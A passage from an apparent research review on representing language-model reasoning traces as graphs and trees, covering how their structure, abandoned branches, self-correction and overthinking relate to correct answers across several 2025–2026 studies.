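| Whether two separate steps agree | support, attack | S6 → S9 (support) |

Gemini 3 Pro drew the edges for 1,260 traces, finding the incoming edges of one step at a time. The graphs varied greatly in size. QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps on AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-32B, a model without reasoning training, averaged 29 on questions for debate. Yet the average number of incoming edges per step stayed between 1.3 and 2.0, so a typical step builds on one or two earlier ones.

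To compare models, Lee and colleagues counted how often each combination of step, edge and step occurs, such as a plan that leads to a calculation. They measured the difference between two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. It was 0.010 between the reasoning models QwQ-32B and R1, and 0.083 between the general models Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The two reasoning models' traces had nearly the same structure, even though different companies trained them from different starting points.

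Gemini's habits as the annotator can't easily explain this, because it drew the graphs of the general models too. Shared training text might explain it, but nobody outside the two companies can confirm whether their training data overlaps. The subject also matters more than the model, since traces on the same test set group together whichever model wrote them.

Two patterns of edges involve assumptions, which are steps that the model marks as possibly false. In 161 cases, a later step contradicts an assumption, as in a proof by contradiction. In 2,514 cases, one assumption leads to another. Lee and colleagues associate this second pattern with depth-first search, which follows one option to its end before trying the next. Together, the two patterns cover 41.9% of all assumptions.

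The larger number, about two per trace, shows that models often work through cases one at a time, but not that they cover every case. The edge would look the same for "Suppose x is even" followed by "Suppose x is odd", which covers every case, and for "Suppose x is 2" followed by "Suppose x is 3", which may be the start of a search or a pair of guesses.

Because the graphs link each step to its premises, they also show where errors lead. Another Gemini model judged whether each reasoning step was correct. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no path to a final answer, 6.0% had a path to a correct answer, and 14.4% had a path to a wrong one. The 79.6% figure is probably too high, because the automatic edges are much less reliable than the step labels, and a single missing edge can make an error look unused.

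*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles so that a program can check the nodes. Each node is a claim about the puzzle, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9". GPT-5.2 extracts the claims with some help from fixed patterns, and the puzzle software marks each one it can check as right or wrong. GPT-5-mini then looks for a rule that derives each claim from earlier ones, and inserts a placeholder if a premise is missing. In the 360 example, it would have to insert a placeholder for the nine pairs that are counted in S9 but never listed in the trace.

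They use the graph to measure how focused the reasoning is. Imagine pouring equal amounts of water into every claim that has no premises, and letting it flow along the arrows, splitting equally wherever a claim has several outgoing edges. The entropy H says how widely the flow spreads over the claims. Efficiency compares this with the most diffuse case and the most focused one:

efficiency = (log V − H) ÷ (log V − log C)

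V is the number of claims in the graph, and C is the number needed to state the solution. For a trace with 100 claims, 10 of them needed to state the solution, H is log 20 and the efficiency is 0.70 if the flow is as spread out as an even flow over 20 claims. The efficiency falls to 0.30 if the flow is as spread out as an even flow over 50 claims.

Drawing a trace as a graph can show how directly it reaches the solution. In two traces, the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved the same puzzle, but one trace went fairly directly from observations to solution while the other included many side claims. Across solved puzzles, efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05), but longer traces tended to have more verification claims relative to claims that supported the solution (0.53).

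However, efficiency predicts correctness less well than the number of claims does. Efficiency had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of correct claims, while the number of claims had a correlation of −0.67. Berdoz and colleagues attribute the second figure to difficulty, since harder puzzles produce both larger graphs and more errors. That is a good reason not to treat size as a measure of quality, but most of what predicts errors here still has little to do with the pattern of the edges. The edges are also less reliable than the claims they connect. In a manual check of 200 derivations, 75.5% were entirely correct.

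### Graphs made from hidden states

A graph can also be built from the model's internal activity, without another language model reading the text. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) treats each line of a trace as a step and averages the hidden states of its tokens. A clustering program then sorts the lines from all the questions into 200 groups with similar averages. Each group is a node, and an edge joins two groups when the model writes a line from one directly after a line from the other.

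Each node here is a group of steps of the same kind, such as multiplications, additions or lines with "wait". If the model multiplies, writes "Wait" and multiplies again, the graph contains a loop, even if the model hasn't returned to an earlier idea. The 360 example would probably have a loop from S6 through S7 to S8, although the model multiplies different numbers in S8 for a different purpose.

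Minegishi and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with its base model. The reasoning model's graphs had about five loops per question, far more than the base model's graphs had. They also had larger diameters, meaning the two most distant connected nodes were farther apart. Among models of different sizes, the largest and most accurate one had the most loops and the largest diameter. The researchers conclude that returning to earlier nodes and exploring widely help a model reason.

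Length could explain much of this. If a model picked among the 200 groups at random, never choosing the same one twice in a row, a trace of 10 lines would contain a loop 17% of the time, and a trace of 40 lines 98% of the time. Real traces aren't random, but reasoning models write many more lines than base models, so they would have more loops even if they moved between groups in the same way. A longer trace can also reach more distant nodes. Comparing the two models on stretches of equal length would control for length.

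Some loops are unhelpful. Every graph from the 14-billion-parameter model contained at least one loop, a higher share than for the more accurate 32-billion-parameter model. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model switching back and forth between languages.

### How well does structure predict a correct answer?

If the structure of a trace matters, we should be able to predict from the drawing alone whether the answer is right. Jiang and colleagues tested this on five reasoning models and four sets of questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Averaged over the question sets, predictions from trace length were right 67% to 72% of the time, and predictions from the trees were right 71% to 77% of the time. The trees improved most on length on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the gain was 7 to 15 percentage points.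 On programming problems, the gain was below 2 points for every model.

Each node in these trees also carries the number of tokens written so far, so the graph neural network could use length as well as shape. Shape still seems to add something, since length alone did worse. Trees pointed to a wrong answer when they had too many branches or too many thoughts at one step, but also when they ran straight to a late step or skipped steps.

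The predictor in *ReJump* is 92% accurate on MATH-500, where always guessing the more common outcome would give 69%. This result is less impressive than it looks because one of the predictor's six inputs is the share of the model's attempts that were correct, which leaves much less to predict. That input accounts for 85% of the predictor's measured importance.

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner test in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, using a method called CoT2Graph. A program cuts each trace at words such as "Therefore", "However" and "Wait" and merges very short pieces. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, then classifies every pair of steps by whether the later step infers something from the earlier one, uses it as background, comments on it, reflects on it or repeats it. It also rates the strength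 of each link from 0 to 10. An average trace has 62 steps, which make 1,891 pairs.

The program next merges steps that repeat each other into one node. This can create loops, because an arrow that used to lead to the repetition now leads back to the original. A graph neural network receives each node's position and number of edges, and each edge's type and strength, but none of the text. The table shows how often the network correctly predicted whether an answer to a GPQA question was right.

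| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

CoT2Graph beats LCoT2Tree by 1.8 to 2.5 points and trace length by 3.4 to 7.8. The ranking is the same for all three models, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. But each test used 100 traces, so a gap of 2.5 points is two or three traces. For the first model, the standard deviation across random splits of the data was 2.3 points for CoT2Graph and 2.8 for LCoT2Tree, about as large as the gap between them.

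Banfi and colleagues also removed parts of the input to find out what the prediction depends on. Hiding the edge types lowered accuracy on the first model's traces to 66.1%, almost the same as for length alone. Accuracy was 68.4% when the edge types were kept but the predictor received only averages over the whole graph, so it couldn't follow any connection. The mix of edge types in a trace therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the exact pattern of connections adds about two points.

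The signal transfers poorly between models. A predictor trained on the first model's traces scored a macro F1 of 50.0 on MiMo's, about what guessing would achieve. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't reward a predictor for favouring the more common outcome. A predictor trained on MiMo's own traces scored only 51.5 despite being 64.8% accurate, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from favouring the common outcome.

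A wrong answer often doesn't change the structure. If S6 in the 360 example read "4·3·2 = 26", the nodes and edges would be the same. The same kind of graph neural network recognised only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had marked as factually wrong or unsupported, but about two-thirds of the redundant ones. Jiang and colleagues also found well-structured trees that ended in wrong answers because the model had misread the question or miscalculated.

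Difficulty is another possible reason why structure and correctness go together. A hard question may lead to both a tangled trace and a wrong answer, without the tangle causing the error. Choosing between several answers to the same question avoids this problem. Banfi and colleagues did this on MMLU-Pro with five answers per question. On average, 43.2% of the answers were right, while the answer whose graph looked best was right 54.5% of the time. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 68.3%.

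This is the best evidence that the signal is real, since all five traces answer the same question. The advantage over the best method without graphs was 2.9 percentage points, or about five of the roughly 180 test questions. Jiang and colleagues report a similar result on hard programming problems, where choosing a trace by its tree gave 61.5% accuracy and choosing the shortest gave 56.9%. Those percentages fit a test of 65 problems, so the difference would be three problems.

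Banfi and colleagues then looked at which nodes most influenced the predictions. For correct answers, these were mostly in the first quarter of the trace, where the model plans and divides up the problem. For wrong answers, they were more often in the middle, at steps that draw on many earlier ones. These patterns describe what the predictor relies on, so changing a trace to match the pattern for correct answers might not improve its answer.

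### Does a search-like drawing show that the model searches?

A tree with abandoned branches looks like the record of a search. Whether it is one depends partly on who drew it.

| Construction | A node is | An edge means | What draws the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCoT2Tree | part of a thought | the next stage of the solution | DeepSeek-V3 and a fixed rule |
| ReJump | a partial solution | the child needs the parent's result | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
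| ReasoningFlow | a sentence or clause | one of 14 relations | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Puzzle claim graph | a claim about the puzzle | a derivation or restatement | mainly GPT-5-mini |
| CoT2Graph | a stretch of text | one of five relations, with a strength | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Hidden-state graph | a group of similar lines | the model wrote one after the other | a clustering program |

In five of the six, another language model reads the trace and decides what connects to what. If told to return a tree, it will do so for almost any text. A textbook page that solves the divisor problem by two methods would also get two branches, although its author knew both methods in advance and wasn't searching for anything. The drawing shows how the text is organised, which a reader can check against the trace, but not how the reasoning model produced the text.

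Unlike a search program, which can backtrack by restoring an earlier state and ignoring what it did since, a language model can only add to the text. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper, draws a tree in which each node is the entire text up to some point, so any finished trace, including any backtracking, is a single path from the root. The paper calls this tree "purely a notational device", because the model works only from the text so far.

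When the model revives the pairs branch in S9, its input still includes S6, with the answer 24. It might therefore have written "12 pairs" by halving 24, even though the search tree shows S9 and S6 on separate branches, as if two methods had independently reached the same answer. The trace never lists the other nine pairs, so it fits either explanation.

As the previous section described, the measured effects of hiding a step from later text (attention suppression) don't identify the links in *ReasoningFlow* significantly better than linking each step to the nearest ones before it. So the drawn links may not be the dependencies the model uses, although attention suppression is an imperfect measure.

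Some models learn to write out a search. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) trains a model on arithmetic puzzles with traces that contain a special BACK move. The training starts with random exploration and continues with solutions found by A\*, a standard search algorithm. A program can read the tree directly from such a trace, without an annotator who might add structure that isn't there. Traces from ordinary reasoning models have no such marker, and the word "Alternatively" is a poor substitute for one.

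A trace can contain a real search and still end in a wrong answer. *TsuGO* (2026) extracts trees from traces on problems from the board game Go, where the model must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. Traces that end in a wrong move are often well structured. The model searches the right area of the board, but assigns its verdict to the wrong branch or loses track of the coordinates.

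Experiments could test more directly than drawings whether a model is searching. If the model in the 360 example drops the list because listing is slow, then changing S4 to "This is nearly done" should make it continue the list more often. If it chooses between branches by comparing their results, changing one branch's result should change which branch it follows. Puzzles suit these experiments because a program can check whether an abandoned branch was really a dead end. *ARBOR* (2026) already builds its trees from intermediate results and hypotheses of this kind, to find where a model drops a goal it could still have reached.

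## Which step types and structures go with correct answers?

Some language models gain much more than others from the same training, and the kinds of step they already write may explain why. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game at first, but after 250 rounds of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

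Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' traces: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. In backward chaining, the model works back from the goal. For example, to reach 32, it might note that 32 is 8 × 4 and then look for a way to make 8.

Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common, while Llama continued to show little of either. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

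### Teaching the behaviours first

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the behaviours caused the gain. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the behaviours, a procedure they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better.

Two control groups show that length alone doesn't explain this. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the priming examples contained either no reasoning or meaningless filler as long as the real traces. Wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones if they displayed the behaviours.

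This makes sense if priming mainly supplies behaviours for reinforcement learning to select. The training rewards whole outputs, so it can strengthen a behaviour, such as giving up a bad combination, only if the model already shows it in some successful attempts. After priming with all four behaviours, training increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two.

However, every priming set that displayed any of the behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification or subgoal setting would have been enough alone. Countdown also suits backtracking unusually well, because a player can quickly try many combinations and see at once whether each one works. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar gain by training Llama on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages that contained many examples of the four behaviours, while pages with few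 examples helped little. This suggests a model can learn the behaviours from more general text, but the test was still Countdown.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, raised a model's accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8% without further training. They found an internal pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model ran. All four behaviours became more common, with about 5.8 more verifications per trace. But in the researchers' statistical model, these behaviours account for only about a fifth of the effect on accuracy. The intervention must have helped in other ways too, perhaps by making the model try a wider range of combinations.

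### What training increases and what predicts success

A behaviour can help a model learn without being a good sign that a particular answer is right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with general ones from the same families, using 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and six test sets, three of them with images. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 traces.

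The reasoning models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty much more often than the general models did. Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' traces, depending on the test set, and in 3% to 15% of the general models' traces. The other two behaviours showed similar gaps. Trace length explained part of these gaps but not all.

To see which behaviours go with success, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated what they call behavioural lift:

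lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

The table gives the lift for four of the behaviours in percentage points. The middle column pools all the text-only models and questions. The last column comes from one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, which answered each of 250 MATH-500 questions eight times so that traces for the same question could be compared.

| Behaviour | Lift, everything pooled | Lift, same question |
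|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing hypotheses | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training increases behaviours other than the ones that best predict success. Well-matched confidence has by far the highest pooled lift of the four, but reasoning models show it about as often as general models do.

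That label is more a verdict on the whole trace than a kind of step, though, and GPT-4o had the correct answer when it assigned the label. Of the text-only traces that received it, 99.6% had the right answer. A well-calibrated model should sometimes express doubt and then turn out to be wrong, but GPT-4o gave the label to only 1.7% of Qwen3-4B's wrong traces. It also rarely gave the label to correct answers reached by bad reasoning, which Nyandwi and colleagues take as evidence that the label doesn't merely record correctness. But GPT-4o also decided which reasoning was bad, again with access to the correct answer.

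The contrast is also weaker in the last column. Among answers to the same question, self-correction predicts success almost as strongly as well-matched confidence does, and expressing uncertainty no longer predicts failure. Part of the change may come from looking at one model instead of many, but the pooled figures also mix easy and hard questions, and models both express more doubt and fail more often on hard ones.

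Doubt may also follow a mistake instead of causing one. Lee and colleagues looked at reasoning models' comments on their own earlier steps and had a judge assess the same steps. The judge rated the steps correct 78.1% of the time when the model's comment was positive, 66.2% when it was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. If doubts tend to follow real errors, traces with more doubt will contain more errors, even if the doubting helps.

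### Recovering after a failure

The same confusion affects self-correction, because it is most needed when something has already gone wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore looked separately at traces in which GPT-4o had found at least one failure, such as an invalid inference or a misread question. Those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without. On MATH-500, reasoning models recovered in 40.8% of such traces and general models in 17.8%.

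Correction seems to matter most when there is an error to fix, and a small lift over all traces can hide this. These figures don't show how often a check finds an error. GPT-4o may also have been more likely to label a revision a correction when it knew that the final answer was right.

Another weakness of the recovery rate is that one of the failures, the "lucky guess", is defined as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so it always counts as a recovery. Skipping a necessary step also counts as a failure, even when the shortcut works. This may partly explain an odd result on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, where general models took more shortcuts than reasoning models but "recovered" more often (24.5% to 11.1%) and were more accurate. On two of the image-based sets, reasoning models recovered about as often as general models but made fewer logical errors.

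Nyandwi and colleagues also tried to change the behaviours by prompting Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In one prompt, they asked the model to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant theory and notice missing information. In another, they asked it to express doubt at every step.

| Test set | Prompt for high-lift behaviours | No added prompt | Prompt for constant doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
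| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 62.0% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | 49.8% | 49.1% | 45.6% |

The differences on GPQA could be chance. On the other two sets, forcing the model to doubt everything clearly lowered its accuracy. The reason the other prompt helped is less clear. On MATH-500, that prompt raised the share of traces with well-matched confidence only from 58.6% to 62.0%, but it cut the share expressing uncertainty from 55.0% to 33.8%. The gain may have come from less hedging or from naming the right theory early. Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

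### Length, review and abandoned steps

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured properties of whole traces rather than single behaviours. They wanted to settle a disagreement between studies that had improved accuracy by adding "wait" to a trace to make the model continue and studies that had found shorter reasoning does better.

Ten reasoning models answered 300 questions from HARP, a collection of American mathematics competition problems, and all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The HARP questions were split evenly across six levels of difficulty. Each model answered every question 16 times, producing about 8,000 traces per model. The models were R1 and two smaller related models, three Qwen3 models, two sizes of gpt-oss, Grok 3 mini, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still returned its full reasoning.

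Feng and colleagues concentrate on three measures:

- Length is the number of characters in the trace. They avoid tokens because different models divide text into tokens differently.
- The review ratio is the share of characters in passages that check, restate, delete or go back over existing material without advancing the solution.
- The failed-step fraction is the share of steps on abandoned branches.

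To calculate the review ratio, a program cuts the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", and the language model Llama 4 Maverick labels each piece as progress or review. The researchers also labelled 30 traces themselves and found that 64% of the text was review. Llama missed about a sixth of that review text but rarely mistook progress for review. In the 360 example, S7 to S9 are review, so the ratio is about 29%.

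To compute the failed-step fraction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns the trace into a graph and colours the failed attempts. "Failed" means abandoned, whether or not the steps contain a mistake. In the 360 example, the model abandons the list of pairs from S2 and S3, so the fraction is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, although both steps are correct. If Claude merged S2 with S3 and S7 with S8, the fraction would be 1 ÷ 8, or about 0.13. If it treated the list as revived in S9, the fraction would be zero.

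A low failed-step fraction doesn't always mean the answer is correct. If a model follows a bad approach to the end, it abandons no steps, so the fraction is zero even though the answer is wrong.

### Why compare traces on the same question?

A hard question can lead to both a tangled trace and a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that R1 asked itself questions and shifted perspective more often on harder problems. Analyzing easy and hard questions together can therefore make a harmless behavior look harmful.

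Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one 16 times each, and its accuracy on each question is the same whether or not it abandons an approach. The numbers below are invented.

| Question | Right, with an abandoned approach | Right, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 4 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Hard | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Both together | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |

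Abandoning an approach makes no difference on either question, but the combined figures show a gap of 25 percentage points because most of the traces with an abandoned approach come from the hard question.

Feng and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting each question's average. If 12 of 16 traces on a question are right, each right trace gets 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. They adjust length, review ratio and failed-step fraction in the same way, then correlate the adjusted values. Questions that a model always or never solved drop out because they don't have both right and wrong traces to compare.

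After this adjustment, traces with fewer abandoned steps were more often right for all ten models on both test sets. Shorter traces and traces with less review were also more often right for most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on mathematics when it reviewed more, and some of the DeepSeek models did better on easier mathematics questions with longer traces or more review. The relationships were clearest on the hardest mathematics problems. How early the first failed step came made little difference.

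Comparing traces on one question still doesn't show what caused the difference between them. If a model happens to start with a good method, its trace will be short, contain no abandoned steps and reach the right answer. If it happens to start with a poor method, it must either abandon it or fail. Correct traces could therefore have a low failed-step fraction because they began well, even if abandoned steps do no harm themselves.

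### Choosing among 64 traces

Feng and colleagues report two experiments that they consider causal. In one, each model answered each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and each GPQA Diamond question 64 times, and the researchers picked the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction for each question. This was more accurate than picking at random for every model on both test sets, by about 5 to 13 percentage points on AIME. Picking the shortest trace or the one with the least review usually helped less.

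This is useful in practice, and it adds to the evidence from Jiang and colleagues that structure can help predict a correct answer. Claude probably didn't simply recognise the right answers, since it was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics and drew the graphs without seeing a solution. But a gain of 5 to 13 points on 30 problems is only about two to four problems. The error bars come from resampling the 64 traces for each problem, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with other problems.

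In a further test on HARP, picking Qwen's shortest trace, or the one with the least review, unexpectedly reduced its accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training. But a model that remembered the answers would probably be right when it wrote little, so this explanation needs more support.

Even a large gain from selection can't show that abandoned steps cause wrong answers, because selection doesn't change the traces. A doctor who selects people without a fever will get a healthier group, but that doesn't show that fever made the others ill.

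### Deleting a failed branch

The other experiment changes the traces. Feng and colleagues took 80 traces by R1 and 160 by the larger gpt-oss model, all ending in wrong answers to HARP problems. Claude marked where each failed branch began. The researchers then cut the trace just after the branch and had the model continue eight times from each of three versions: one with the whole branch, one with a short summary in its place, and one with neither. They did this for the first failed branch and again for the last, producing 11,520 continuations. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

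| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch summarised | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| R1, last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch biases the reasoning that follows, even after the model has abandoned it. The conference version of *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* keeps this conclusion.

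For these traces, there is good evidence that the branch caused the difference, because the model continued from the same opening with and without it. The result may not apply to failed branches in general, because the researchers edited only traces that had ended in wrong answers.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer before it starts a branch that it will later abandon. Half the time the branch yields useful information that raises the chance to 60%, and half the time it yields misleading information that lowers the chance to zero. The average chance is still 30%, so the branch makes no difference on average.

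Confused traces make up five-sevenths of the traces that end wrong, because all confused traces end wrong but only 40% of the others do. Within this group, the average chance of success after the branch is therefore 2/7 × 60%, or about 17%. Deleting the branch returns the chance to 30%, an apparent gain of 13 points, even though such branches do no harm on average. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* proves the opposite effect for traces that end correctly, where the chance of success rises.

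R1 did worse after the last failed branch (9.7%) than after the first (20.9%). Selection of this kind could also explain that drop, because the chance of success falls on average as a trace that will end wrong goes on. The same pattern would appear if each failed branch did further damage.

### What the summaries add

For R1, replacing a branch with a short summary of the failed approach gave 85% of the benefit of deletion at the first branch and 92% at the last. Most of the harm therefore came from the branch's detailed text, and the summarized information was nearly harmless.

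The larger gpt-oss model responded differently at its first failed branch. Replacing the branch with a summary gave only 17% of the benefit of removing it, so a brief description did almost as much harm as the whole branch. The idea itself, or the way the summary described it, seems to have misled the model. A longer prefix can't be the cause, because the summary had already removed most of the extra text.

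But summarizing the branches doesn't remove the selection effect, because they still come from traces that ended wrong. R1's results could mean that long failed branches are distracting in general, or that these branches contained specific harmful mistakes that the summaries left out.

Deleting failed branches from traces that reached correct answers as well would help settle this. If failed branches are harmful in general, the deletions should raise the average chance of success across correct and incorrect traces together, whereas if selection explains the result, losses in correct traces should offset the gains in incorrect ones. Deleting equally long stretches of productive reasoning from the incorrect traces would also show whether the failed branches were worse than the surrounding text.

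Failed branches explain only some of the wrong answers. After a failed branch was deleted, between 64% and 76% of the continuations still ended in a wrong answer.

### How an unused error can still do harm

The graphs by Lee and colleagues seem to conflict with the finding that removing dead ends helps. As the previous section described, 79.6% of the wrong steps in their reasoning models' traces have no path to a final answer, so removing them may seem unlikely to improve that answer.

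Part of the answer is that the two studies count different things. Lee and colleagues count wrong steps, wherever they occur, while Feng and colleagues count abandoned steps, many of which are correct, like S2 and S3 in the 360 example. Missing links can make a real error look unused. They can also make a sound step look unsupported, because the model that judged each step saw only the earlier steps linked to it.

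The links show what a step builds on in the text, but when the model writes that step, its input also includes everything it has rejected.

A model playing the Game of 24 with 3, 11, 11 and 12 might begin with 12 × 3 = 36, get 36 − 11 − 11 = 14 and drop that attempt. It might then start again with 12 × 3 = 36 and get 36 − 11/11 = 35. The second attempt uses nothing from the first, so a graph could show them as separate branches, with no path from the first attempt to the final answer. Yet the first attempt may have made the model more likely to repeat the same opening and miss the solution, (3 − 11/11) × 12.

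In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that seeing a wrong solution can make models less accurate, even when they are told to check it before writing their own. They gave 11 models problems with a complete wrong solution attached and compared the results with those from solving the problems from scratch. On 653 Game of 24 puzzles, one wrong solution reduced the larger gpt-oss model's accuracy from 77.3% to 56.9% and Qwen3-32B's from 78.5% to 43.4%.

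They then drew each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. The models' new solutions were closer to the earlier wrong solution than the ones they wrote from scratch were, even when the prompt identified the earlier solution as wrong. The models therefore repeated part of the wrong solution's structure without adopting its result.

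The effect was much weaker in stronger models. On ten difficult problems from AIME 2024, a wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.1% and left Gemini 3 Pro's at 98.8%, while the smaller gpt-oss model's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. But GPT-5 lost about 6 percentage points on a similar set from AIME 2025. Much of the evidence that models can't recover from a failed attempt may therefore apply less to the best models of late 2026.

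A complete solution in the prompt also differs from a branch that the model started and abandoned itself, a case Cheng and colleagues leave to future work. Their result makes it plausible that an unused error can bias later steps, but it doesn't show how often this happens in an ordinary trace.

Recognising the error doesn't always undo its effect. When the smaller gpt-oss model correctly judged the earlier solution to be wrong, it still did much worse than from a fresh start, although two Nemotron models largely recovered. Cheng and colleagues then trained the gpt-oss model to start over whenever it found an error. On AIME 2024, its accuracy with a wrong solution in view rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached without one. On three other competition sets, its accuracy rose by only 2 to 7 points.

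## How much reasoning comes after the answer has been found?

A model can keep reasoning after it has reached the right answer. Researchers call this overthinking when the extra text adds little or does harm. The claim that reasoning models overthink goes back to *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024), in which Chen, Xu and colleagues asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, had the answer within 39 tokens but wrote 901. It reached the answer 13 times, using methods such as counting objects, solving an equation and converting the numbers to binary. On average, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models.

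Chen and colleagues call each part of a response that contains an answer a "solution", and propose two measures. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens up to and including the first correct answer, averaged over all questions. A response with no correct answer counts as zero. The response to 2 + 3 reached the correct answer in 39 of its 901 tokens, or 4.3%. Process efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that belong to solutions using a new method. The thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 used seven methods, and the first solutions by each method took 323 tokens in total, or 35.8% of the response.

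For R1 on MATH-500, outcome efficiency was 51.0% and process efficiency was 66.2%. When a response contained any correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time.

Outcome efficiency is a flawed measure of waste because wrong answers lower it as much as wasted tokens do. QwQ-32B-Preview had similar scores on AIME 2024 (38.4%) and ASDiv, a set of primary-school word problems (41.9%), even though it solved only 46.7% of the AIME problems and 96.9% of the ASDiv ones. Dividing efficiency by accuracy gives a rough figure for the solved problems alone. On these, about 18% of the tokens came after the first correct answer on AIME, and about 57% on ASDiv. (Both shares would be higher if some responses reached the right answer and then lost it.) R1 also wrote more solutions for easier problems, with an average of 4.6 on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.9 on the two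 hardest.

### When has a model found its answer?

In the 360 example, the answer 24 first appears in S6, so four of the ten sentences come after it. Other studies use forced answers instead, which can put the point somewhere else. Suppose that interrupting the model after each sentence gives these invented answers:

| Interrupted after | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 | S8 | S9 | S10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
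| Forced answer | 20 | 24 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The first correct forced answer comes at S2, with 80% of the sentences still to come. The model first writes an answer at S6, with 40% left, and the forced answer stops changing at S8, with 20% left. Papers often treat each of these points as the moment when the model "had the answer".

The first written answer is the easiest point to find, because a program can search the text for it. But it can come after the model has found the answer, since a model that has the prime factors in S5 may already be able to give 24. It can also come before the model has found the answer, if the number appears by coincidence or as a guess.

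Measuring from the first correct forced answer tends to overstate the excess, because it counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options at ten separate points would be right at least once 94% of the time. Measuring from the point where the answer stops changing avoids this problem, but one odd answer late in the trace can make that point much later. In the example, the model may have given the forced answer of 20 after S7 only because the researcher interrupted it just after it wrote "Wait".

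All three also depend on hindsight. At S6 the model doesn't know that 24 is right, so the later reasoning is wasted only from the point of view of someone who knows the answer, or who knows that nothing later will change it. (How often checks do catch a mistake is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

### Between a fifth and three-quarters of the trace

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) made each model answer after every reasoning step and found the first answer that matched its final one. In five models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. The models were three models related to R1, a small Nemotron model and Qwen3-30B. The questions came from MATH-500, two years of AIME, GPQA Diamond and OlympiadBench.

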